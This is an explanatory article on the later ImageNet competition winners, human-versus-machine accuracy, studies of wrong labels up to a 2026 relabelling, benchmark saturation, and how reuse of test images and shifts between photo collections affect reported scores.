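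For the competition, Microsoft built ResNet-152, a network of 152 layers. To limit computation, each block used 1 by 1 filters to reduce the number of feature maps before a 3 by 3 layer and to restore it afterwards, much as Google had done. The network needed 11.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG's 19-layer network. Its error on the validation images was 4.49%, compared with 5.71% for a 34-layer residual network. Microsoft's winning entry averaged the outputs of six networks, only two of which had 152 layers, and had an error of 3.57%.

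Microsoft also won the localisation and detection tasks that year. On COCO, a newer collection of photographs for object detection, the team replaced a VGG network with a residual one and left the rest of the detector unchanged. The detector's mean average precision rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

### The last two winners

The 2016 winner, a Chinese team called Trimps-Soushen, had an error of 2.99%. Its entry relied mainly on averaging the predictions of several existing designs, including Inception and residual networks, but the available networks had also improved. Inception-ResNet-v2, a design from that year that added residual connections to Inception modules, had an error of 4.9% on one large crop, compared with 5.5% for ResNet-152.

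The final winner did have a new component. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, let the network turn whole feature maps up or down depending on the photograph. A filter's weights are the same for every image, and each filter covers only a small area. Their block adds information about the whole image in three steps:

1. Squeeze. The program averages each feature map to a single number. A map with the values 2, 6, 4 and 0 becomes 3.
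2. Excitation. Two small fully connected layers take the averages of all the maps and compute a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each map.
3. Scaling. The program multiplies each map by its multiplier. With 0.5, the map above becomes 1, 3, 2 and 0.

Backpropagation trains the two small layers along with the rest of the network. Adding the blocks to a 50-layer residual network lowered its top-5 error from 7.48% to 6.62%, close to the 6.52% of a 101-layer network. The number of multiplications rose by only 0.26%, but each training step took 10% longer. The benefit shrank with depth, from 0.86 percentage points at 50 layers to 0.61 at 152.

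The team's competition entry averaged the predictions of a small number of such networks and had an error of 2.25%, a quarter lower than the previous year's winner. The team's largest network, SENet-154, had an error of 3.79% by itself, using one large crop of each image.

### New designs or more averaging?

The effect of averaging is visible when one compares the winners with a single network and a single crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Single-network figures are for the validation images and those for the full entries are for the test images:

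| Year | Network | One network, one crop | One network, several crops or sizes | Full entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | not given | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 10.1% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet-154 | 4.5% | not given | 2.3% |

From 2014 to 2017, the error of a single network on a single crop fell by 56%, and the error of the full entry fell by 66%. Better networks therefore account for most of the improvement. Averaging predictions across networks and crops also began to help more, removing a third of GoogLeNet's errors in 2014 and about half of the errors in 2015 and 2017.

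Some of the improvement in networks came from better training. When Hu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152 with their own settings, its single-crop error fell from 6.7% to 6.3% with no change to the design. Adding their blocks reduced it to 5.7%. SENet-154 reached 4.5% by also using a different underlying network and other refinements.

### Why the competition ended

Berg has said that the organisers tried to retire one part of the competition in 2014, but companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having a common benchmark. Park and colleagues count 35 entries in 2010, 29 in 2012, a peak of 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017.

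The competition most likely closed because researchers had little left to learn from classification. The winning error fell by less than one percentage point in each of the last two years, and many researchers considered the task solved. *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), ImageNet's programme for the final workshop, scheduled speakers to discuss what remained to be done, "from cognitive vision, to robot vision, and beyond". Classifying an object, for example, does not show a robot what the object is for or how to pick it up.

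The organisers kept the benchmark available and, on 26 July 2017, handed the three remaining tasks to Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions (ImageNet, 2017). The tasks were to locate objects from the 1,000 categories, detect objects from 200 classes in photographs, and detect objects from 30 classes in video.

Errors kept falling after the competition ended, partly because researchers trained networks on far more images. Hu and colleagues cite a network that was first trained on about a billion loosely labelled pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Using one crop of each image, this single network had a top-5 error of 2.4%, nearly as low as the last winner achieved by averaging several networks.

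### Networks without convolution

With that much data, networks could do without convolution. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16. In each layer, the network updates its description of every square with a weighted mix of information from all the others, using weights it computes from the image. This mechanism, called attention, lets distant parts of a photograph affect each other from the first layer on, while a convolutional network has to build up such connections over many layers.

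The Vision Transformer drops most of the built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and has to learn this from examples. Trained only on the competition's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than residual networks of similar size. When both were first trained on 300 million images, it was more accurate. Later work suggests that the amount of data and computing matters more than the choice between the two designs. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images and found them as accurate as transformers trained with similar computing power. Transformers also learn their weights by backpropagation and still use residual connections.

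## Human accuracy, wrong labels and the limit of the score

In early 2015, Microsoft claimed to have surpassed the human level, a top-5 error of 5.1%. That number came from one person, who had labelled 1,500 of the competition's test images for the organisers.

### One person and 1,500 photographs

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 training images for each category. The annotator picked five categories for each test image. People without practice found this extremely hard, often because they didn't know the right category was on the list, so the organisers relied on two annotators who had trained for the task.

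The first practised on 500 images before labelling the 1,500. This was evidently Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's authors, who writes on his website that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet". The second practised on 100 images and labelled 258. Both worked at about one image a minute, though a dog or a monkey could take several minutes. The organisers compared their answers with those of GoogLeNet, the winning entry of 2014:

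| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Person and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The organisers calculated that the first annotator's lead would arise by chance about 2.2% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Their test treated the answers as if they came from two different sets of images. Another test uses only the 118 images that exactly one of the two got right. The annotator got 72 of these right, and a fair coin tossed 118 times would land heads at least that often about 1% of the time, so the lead was probably real.

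The second annotator did much worse than GoogLeNet, and almost half of that person's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. People with no practice do worse still. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports error rates between 11% and 26% for five such people, with a median of 19%. They were staff and friends rather than a random sample, but judging by their median, AlexNet had already passed the typical beginner in 2012.

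### Dog breeds and small objects

The organisers also looked for the cause of each mistake in the larger sample:

| Cause | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) | Person (76 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong official label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow | 6 | 0 |
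| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Unaware that the category existed | none listed | 18 |
| Too few example pictures | none listed | 4 |

Rarer causes, such as extreme close-ups and rotated pictures, account for most of the rest. A person can tell from a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand that they are holding a quill, but GoogLeNet could not do this reliably. However, a person might reject the label "Kelpie" for a brown dog because all 13 example Kelpies were black.

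Twenty-two of the person's mistakes came from not knowing the list or its categories well enough, which has little to do with eyesight. Without them the error rate would have been 54 in 1,500, or 3.6%, the same as Microsoft's winning entry in December 2015. Excluding all 22 is generous to the person, since more practice would not have prevented every one.

The two annotators also made different mistakes. Both labelled 204 of the images, and there were only five that both got wrong, about 2.5%. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 4.9%. A real team of two would not do quite this well, because nobody would know which annotator to believe when they disagreed. Still, the competition let entrants average several networks, while the human figure is for one person working alone.

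### Were the networks of 2015 superhuman?

Microsoft, Google and Baidu reported errors of 4.9%, 4.8% and 4.6% in the first half of 2015. The first annotator made 76 mistakes in 1,500 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.2% for that person's error rate. All three results fall within this interval, so the systems had not clearly beaten even this one person. Microsoft's 3.6% in December is below the interval, so its system probably did beat that person on this measure.

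Top-5 accuracy can be too lenient, because five guesses can cover all five of ImageNet's kinds of turtle, and top-1 accuracy can be too strict, because the single guess may name an object that is in the image but isn't the official label. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, allowed one guess but accepted any correct label. Three of them spent three months judging 182,597 different answers that 72 networks had given for about 40,000 images. Top-5 accuracy overstated this multi-label accuracy by a median of 7.4 percentage points, and top-1 accuracy understated it by 8.9.

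Five of the authors then took the test themselves. They trained on 3,000 images, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories, and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. During the test they could look at 100 training images per category. The table gives their multi-label accuracy on 1,000 validation images. The best network had first trained on a billion pictures from Instagram:

| | All categories | 590 object categories |
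|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Best network, 2020 | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 98.8% |

All five people were more accurate than the networks of early 2015, by three to nine points, so the first announcements were premature. By 2020 the best network was about level with the people overall, but all five people were still more accurate on objects. Only ten images were labeled wrongly by all five people, nine of them showing dogs and one a monkey. The 27 images that all 72 networks got wrong mostly showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

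Shankar and colleagues had an advantage as test-takers because they decided which answers counted as correct. Participants A, B and C had also seen the images before, though not in the previous six months. To limit bias, the team mixed the networks' answers with their own and judged them without seeing who had given each one. Participants D and E had never seen the images and still did at least as well as the best network.

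### Three checks on the labels

The organisers had found only five wrong labels in their 1,500 test images. Later checks of the validation images, whose labels are public, found many more.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used six networks to propose labels. If all six agreed with the official label, the team kept it without human review. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five paid raters saw up to eight possible labels side by side and decided which applied. Seeing the alternatives matters because "quill" seems an acceptable label for one of the photographs until "feather boa" appears next to it. For animals, which the raters often could not tell apart, the official label counted as a sixth vote.

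The raters accepted at least one label for 46,837 images, and the official label was among the accepted ones for 90.0% of these. The first guesses of two networks were accepted slightly more often, about 90.5% of the time. The official label failed the check for 15.7% of the whole validation set, counting the 3,163 images for which the raters accepted no label.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the ImageNet validation set for images where a network confidently predicted a different label from the official one, and their program flagged 5,440. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each image and chose the official label, the network's label, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose the official label alone.

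The program could miss errors, so expert reviewers also checked a sample that included unflagged images. They spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five, and found problems in 16% of the unflagged ones. From this the team estimated that nearly 20% of all labels were wrong. But in more than half of the unflagged images with problems, the official label was right and another label also applied. If such cases are left out, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of labels were wrong.

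Networks were nearing the point where wrong labels might account for most of their remaining mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top networks, which by then had multi-label accuracies above 97%, about the level of person E. Nearly half of the answers scored as mistakes were actually correct. Another 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, however, so the networks still had room to improve. The team collected 68 of the worst cases into a test that a good system should pass almost perfectly, but none of the networks came close to doing so.

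### The relabelling of 2026

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, published in August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, none of them experts in the subjects, and gave each one groups of related categories. Before labelling a group, the annotator studied its images, wrote a working definition of each category and proposed a new name if the official one was misleading. Programs suggested labels and boxes, which the annotator could accept, change or ignore.

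At first the annotators marked every object they could find. This made the labels depend on how hard each person looked, since some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings. The team changed the rule to cover objects that stand out when one first sees the picture. The results were:

| Valid labels | Official label | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
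| One | right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One | wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several | right | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several | wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

In all, 6,036 official labels, about 12%, were wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research to correct. A Saharan horned viper and an American sidewinder look nearly identical to a layperson, and the annotators settled one case by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

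The new labels aren't final either. The team is still checking them against suggestions from AI models that accept both images and text. In an earlier trial on difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they adopted its answer, at least in part, about half the time. The suggestions may also have influenced some decisions. The share of images with several labels is well above the 11% to 22% that earlier projects found, partly because these annotators began by marking everything.

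Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with the 2020 labels of Beyer and colleagues. After he excluded uncertain cases, 11.1% of official labels were wrong according to the new labels and 15.7% according to the 2020 labels. The two sets agreed on whether the official label was right for 86% of images. These figures imply that only about 6% of official labels are wrong according to both. The overall error rate is therefore better established than whether any particular label is wrong.

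### How 0.3% and 12% can both be reported

The organisers collected the validation and test images together and divided them at random, so different kinds of photograph cannot explain the gap between their label error rate of 0.3% and the 2026 figure of 12%. Chance cannot explain it either, since a rate of 12% would mean about 180 wrong labels in 1,500 images, and the organisers found five.

The main difference is in the question asked. The organisers' annotator gave five guesses and had little reason to suspect a label that matched one of them. If 180 of the labels were wrong by the standard of 2026, at least 104 of those must have been among the annotator's guesses, because only 76 labels failed to match. With two similar snakes or two breeds of terrier, the annotator could easily have listed both and matched the label without anyone learning that it named the wrong one.

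The procedures differed too:

| Check | Images that people examined | What they decided | Labels counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, 2014 | 1,500 test images | whether the official label was a mistake | 0.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | 24,889 validation images | which of up to eight labels at a time applied | 15.7% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | 5,440 validation images | official label, another, both or neither | 5.8% |
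| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | all 50,000 validation images | every category with a noticeable object | 12% |

The 2020 figure includes images for which raters accepted no label, and the 2021 figure includes some for which the official label was correct but incomplete. The 2026 annotators had revised the category definitions, so a label could become wrong because its category had changed. A label could also count as wrong if the object was there but too small to notice. 12% is a much better estimate than 0.3% of how often the official label is not the best description of the picture, though part of that 12% depends on rules that another team might have written differently.

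### When better labels change the order

Corrected labels can reverse the order of two models. Volkov and colleagues tested SigLIP2, which learned from pictures paired with text, and DINOv3, which they used with a classifier for the ImageNet categories. On the 48,114 images with at least one valid label, DINOv3 had a top-1 accuracy of 86.5% by the official labels, ahead of SigLIP2 with 85.8%. By the new labels SigLIP2 led with 88.4% to 87.7%. One can see where its lead came from by multiplying each accuracy by the number of images in the group:

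| Images | SigLIP2 correct | DINOv3 correct | SigLIP2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid label, official label right | 26,835 | 26,987 | −152 |
| One valid label, official label wrong | 1,187 | 991 | 196 |
| Several valid labels, official label right | 14,018 | 13,795 | 223 |
| Several valid labels, official label wrong | 508 | 417 | 91 |
| Total | 42,548 | 42,190 | 358 |

DINOv3 was still slightly better on the simplest images, those with one object and the right label. SigLIP2 won because it more often gave a correct answer where the official label was wrong or only one of several possible labels.

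Such reversals mostly occur between models with similar scores. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the order of 34 networks largely unchanged. But when they ranked the networks on only the 1,428 images whose labels they could correct, NASNet fell from first place by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The comparison itself produces part of this reversal, because an answer that matches the wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. The reversal also suggests that larger networks had learned some of the labellers' habits.

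Beyer and colleagues found a clearer sign of this. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that named one of the valid objects at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time, so they must have picked up clues about which object the label would name.

### Top-1 accuracy in 2026

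The new labels helped some kinds of model much more than others. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the same 48,114 images:

| Model | Kind | Official labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| SigLIP2 | image and text | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 71.0% | 77.0% |
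| Gemma 4 | multimodal | 69.5% | 74.9% |

Supervised models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points. Multimodal models, general-purpose systems that accept both images and text, gained five to six. The multimodal models had probably had less opportunity to learn how ImageNet's labellers used each category, which would also help explain their lower scores. They were much better than the supervised models at using writing in a picture. On 284 images where identifying the object requires reading, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 76.0% for all single-label images, while the supervised EfficientNetV2 did worse than usual.

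The highest top-1 accuracy on the official labels was 91.3%, for EVA-02. Beyer and colleagues measured 56.4% for AlexNet. The two figures cover slightly different images, because EVA-02's excludes the 1,886 with no valid label. Its accuracy on all 50,000 would be between 87.9% and 91.7%, depending on how many of the excluded images' official labels it matched.

The official label is right for 43,964 of the 48,114 images, so a system that named only what the 2026 annotators saw, and always chose the official label when several were valid, could score at most 91.4%. EVA-02 came within a tenth of a point of this limit, but partly by repeating wrong labels. It matched about 43,940 official labels in all, but gave a valid answer for only about 42,570 of the images whose official label is right. The other 1,370 or so matches must be on about a third of the 4,150 images whose official label is wrong.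 Some of these may be the 2026 annotators' mistakes, but the rest raised the network's score for wrong answers.

### Test sets that inherit the errors

Researchers have built many other tests from ImageNet's images or categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs, than on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six such sets from cases where GPT-5.4 and a larger version of SigLIP2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet, these shared answers were wrong 4.7% of the time by the new labels. On ImageNetV2, they contradicted the official label for 11.2% of 6,801 images, which suggests that at least 436 images are mislabelled. Estimates for the other sets ranged from 293 to 2,861.

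The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on the new photographs as on the old ones. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a network had misclassified. ImageNetV2 gives only one label per image, so some of its 436 cases may have incomplete labels rather than wrong ones.

A common way to make a harder test is to choose images that networks get wrong, and Guo measured how often such images are mislabelled. Of the 50,000 validation images, he found 1,892 that all 66 supervised networks he tried got wrong. According to the 2026 labels, 61% of these were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were what the maker of such a test would want, correctly labelled pictures with a single object.

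The problem is serious in ImageNet-Hard, a test made this way. For 32% of the images it took from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is correct. ImageNet-A has fewer wrong labels. One annotator, who could not see the official labels, found about 10% of them wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. People had gone through the candidate images and kept clear pictures of one object, which seems to have removed the extra errors. Correcting the answers in the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's score by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places, so even a badly labelled test can rank systems fairly well.

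### Why benchmarks stop separating systems

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and found 29 of them highly saturated. They compared the best score s₁ with the fifth best s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, which depends on the number of test questions. If the five best systems are nearly tied, R is close to 0 and the saturation is close to 1.

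A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, probably because developers had spent longer optimising for them, and benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Of the benchmarks under two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, a modest trend that was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to tell. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

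The study did not measure ImageNet, which is old and crowdsourced but has a very large test. Suppose the five best systems scored between 90.8% and 91.3% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, here about 224, to keep large benchmarks from dominating the results. This gives a standard error of 2.7 points and a saturation of 0.97, so the systems look tied. Using all 50,000 images gives a standard error of 0.18 points and a saturation below 0.001, so they look clearly different.

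The full count is the better guide to sampling error, and it implies that ImageNet can still distinguish systems whose scores differ by half a percentage point. But that difference is only 250 images, and the 2026 annotators found wrong official labels on 6,036 images.

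## What a better ImageNet score says about vision

Besides wrong labels, repeated use of the same images is a reason to distrust a small lead on ImageNet. The competition's test labels were private, so most researchers developed and compared their networks on the 50,000 validation images. Those images haven't been replaced since 2012, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) estimates that tens of thousands of papers have used the dataset. If researchers kept designs that happened to suit these particular photographs, some of the progress reported in those papers won't carry over to others.

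### How far off can a score be?

Call a model's accuracy on an endless supply of similar photographs its true accuracy. The score on a test of n images is an estimate of it. Suppose a team settles on k models before seeing any scores, then tests them all. Except with probability d, every one of the k scores will be within ε of the true accuracy, where

ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

The bound follows from an inequality in Hardt and Recht's textbook. For a single model, the chance that the score is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times that bound. Setting 2k × exp(−2ε²n) equal to d and solving for ε gives the formula.

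For n = 50,000 images, k = 1,000 models and d = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) = 10.6. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0103, or about one percentage point. A million models would raise it only to 1.3 points, because k is inside a logarithm.

The formula is also pessimistic because it covers the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, where chance has the largest effect. For a guaranteed margin of exactly one point, it gives a limit of only about 550 models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) did the exact calculation for an accuracy of 75.6%, the average of 66 ImageNet models. They found that a team could test 257,397 models and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy.

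All this assumes that nobody looked at a score before choosing the next model, which is not how research works. A test of 50,000 images can return 50,001 different scores. If the second model depends on the first score, there are 50,001 possible second models, and each of those can lead to 50,001 possible third models. A guarantee has to cover every model that might have come up, at most (n + 1)^k of them after k rounds. Putting that number into the formula in place of k gives:

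| Models tested | Margin if fixed in advance | Margin if chosen by past scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | no guarantee |

The last column is a worst case, but choosing models by their past scores can still inflate a score substantially. In the earlier example, 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Someone who sees all the scores can keep the 460 or so programs with more than 50 right answers and let them vote on each question. The vote will be right on about 97 of the 100 questions, but only half the time on new ones. Hardt and Recht point out that this resembles the ordinary practice of averaging several models. With 50,000 questions the same method would reach only about 53%, so a large test reduces the inflation a good deal. Still, Baidu's 200 submissions in 2014 and 2015 show that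 teams do choose models this way.

### A second set of test images

Recht and colleagues checked for such damage by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, which no existing network could have adapted to. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers viewed the candidates in grids of 48 and picked those that showed the category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it. The grids also included some of the original validation images, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too. For each category, the team then drew ten new pictures with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, and removed by hand any that didn't match the category.

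On the resulting 10,000 images, top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for nearly all models:

| Model | Original images | New images | Fall | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
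| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the old images to 90% on the new ones, a drop equal to about five years of progress. That is too large to be chance, because a sample of 10,000 is accurate to about a point either way. The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet's lead over the Fisher vectors went from 21.4 points to 19.9. That comparison is rough, because the team had to write its own Fisher vector program, which did much worse than the real 2012 entries.

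A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each ten-point gain in accuracy on the old images came with a gain of about eleven points on the new ones. If reuse of the old images had caused the drop in accuracy, one would expect the most recent networks to drop most, because their designers had the most past scores to learn from. Their accuracy fell slightly less than that of older networks. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, but acknowledged that reuse might have added about the same amount to every model's drop, which their experiment could not detect.

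They also showed how easily a collection can become harder. From the same pool of candidates they built two more test sets, one from pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked and one from the ten most-picked pictures in each category:

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
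| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten most-picked | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy is 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. The gap between the best and worst networks is about the same size, excluding AlexNet and a few small networks of similar accuracy.

### Why the matched pictures were harder

A set with an average selection frequency of 0.73 could still be harder than the original images, which averaged 0.71 in this experiment. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the comparison was flawed because ten votes give only a rough measure of how clear a picture is, and the errors do not cancel out when one selects pictures by that measure.

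Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, unclear ones that half of all people would accept and clear ones that 90% would accept. Flickr results are mostly unclear. ImageNet's are mostly clear, because workers had already filtered them once. Now take the pictures that got nine votes out of ten:

| Source | Unclear pictures | Clear pictures | True acceptance rate of those with nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
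| Flickr | 900 | 100 | 83% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 900 | 90% |

About 39 of the clear Flickr pictures get nine votes, but so do about nine of the 900 unclear ones, by chance. In ImageNet, too few unclear pictures get nine votes by chance to matter. So when a Flickr picture is paired with an ImageNet picture that also has nine votes, the Flickr picture tends to be harder.

Engstrom and colleagues showed pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 to new workers, 40 per picture. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were less clear. Reweighting the new pictures by these votes cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes are still a sample, the team tried two corrections for the remaining error, which reduced the fall to 4.6 and 3.6 points. They preferred the second figure, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points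 either way. The same bias appeared in the first team's own data, so it was not just a result of Engstrom's team paying workers more and admitting only people with good records. With five votes per picture instead of ten, the fall in the first team's data grew from 12 points to 14.

The correction also changes the slope from 1.13 in their analysis to 1.01, give or take 0.09. Better networks may therefore have gained nothing extra on the new images. A slope of 1 still means that the networks' gains carried over in full, so the case against serious damage from reuse still holds. The remaining 3.6 points could come from reuse, another difference between the collections, or biases that nobody has modelled. For instance, the original pictures have passed two rounds of judging by different workers, and the new ones only one.

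### Why reuse did so little harm

Real networks make much the same mistakes, whereas the worst case requires models that differ in unhelpful ways, as the coin-tossing programs do. Two models that are each right 75% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of images. Mania and colleagues compared all 2,145 pairs of their 66 models and found that they agreed on 85% of images on average, where unrelated mistakes would have given 62%. When many models are nearly the same, testing them all is less likely to produce a high score by luck than their number suggests. Because of this similarity, researchers could safely test about four times as many models, provided the models were fixed in advance. Similarity also helps when researchers choose models by past scores, but how much depends on how similar all the models they might have chosen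 would be.

Hardt and Recht add that researchers mostly publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best. Scores that fall short have little influence on what others build, which removes most branches from the tree of possible models. They don't think these two habits are the whole explanation.

Arora and Zhang found a way to put an upper limit on how much a single network has overfit to the test images. They ignored the network's millions of weights, because another team can start from different random weights, follow the same recipe and reach about the same accuracy. Only the recipe can carry information about the test images, so they asked how many bits it would take to explain it to an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test was made. This expert would understand "momentum 0.9" but would need an explanation of batch normalisation, which came later and may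 have become popular because it did well on this test.

There are at most 2^b recipes of b bits, so the bound for fixed models applies after all. Arora and Zhang used a version that is tighter when errors are rare. By their count, the recipe for ResNet-152 takes 426 bits if the expert already knows AlexNet's. The network's top-5 error on the validation images was 4.49%, and the highest true error p compatible with that solves

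p = 0.0449 + √(1.386 × p(1 − p) × (426 + 16.6) / 50,000)

The 1.386 is 2 × ln 2, and the 16.6 bits allow for recipes of different lengths and a 5% chance of failure. The resulting limit is 7.39%. It is debatable whether the expert may know about AlexNet. The AlexNet paper was due on 1 June 2012, before teams received that year's images, and the network was developed on the 2010 data. Without AlexNet, the recipe takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%, or 9.49% with a less compact way of counting English words.

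The 9.49% limit is still only about half of AlexNet's 18.2%. If AlexNet's figure is sound, at least 8.7 of the 13.7 points between the two networks should therefore be real. The limit is too loose to confirm most of the smaller improvements made between them.

### Photographs from other collections

An ImageNet score can be accurate for pictures like ImageNet's but a poor guide to performance on others. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros raised this problem in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), a year before AlexNet. They trained a program to guess which of 12 collections a picture came from, including ImageNet, Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guesses. Programs that had learned to recognise an object such as a car from one collection generally did worse on the others.

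ImageNet is much more varied than most of those collections, but its pictures are distinctive too. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) searched for ImageNet's 1,000 categories in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. It selected pictures by their captions, whereas ImageNet's makers had asked people to look at the pictures. The resulting set looked different from ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that networks were far less accurate on the LAION pictures but ranked in the same order. They also mention that ImageNet is probably distinctive in part because keeping only pictures on which workers agree leaves out many that are unusual or ambiguous.

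ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, shows household objects in positions and settings that people rarely photograph. Its makers paid people to take the pictures in their own homes, with instructions on where to put each object, how to turn it and where to stand. A chair might lie on its side on a bed. On the categories the two collections share, networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The drop shows how much the networks had relied on objects appearing in their usual positions and surroundings. ObjectNet is deliberately harsher than ImageNetV2, and the drop does not indicate how a network would do on a typical holiday album, where such views are rare.

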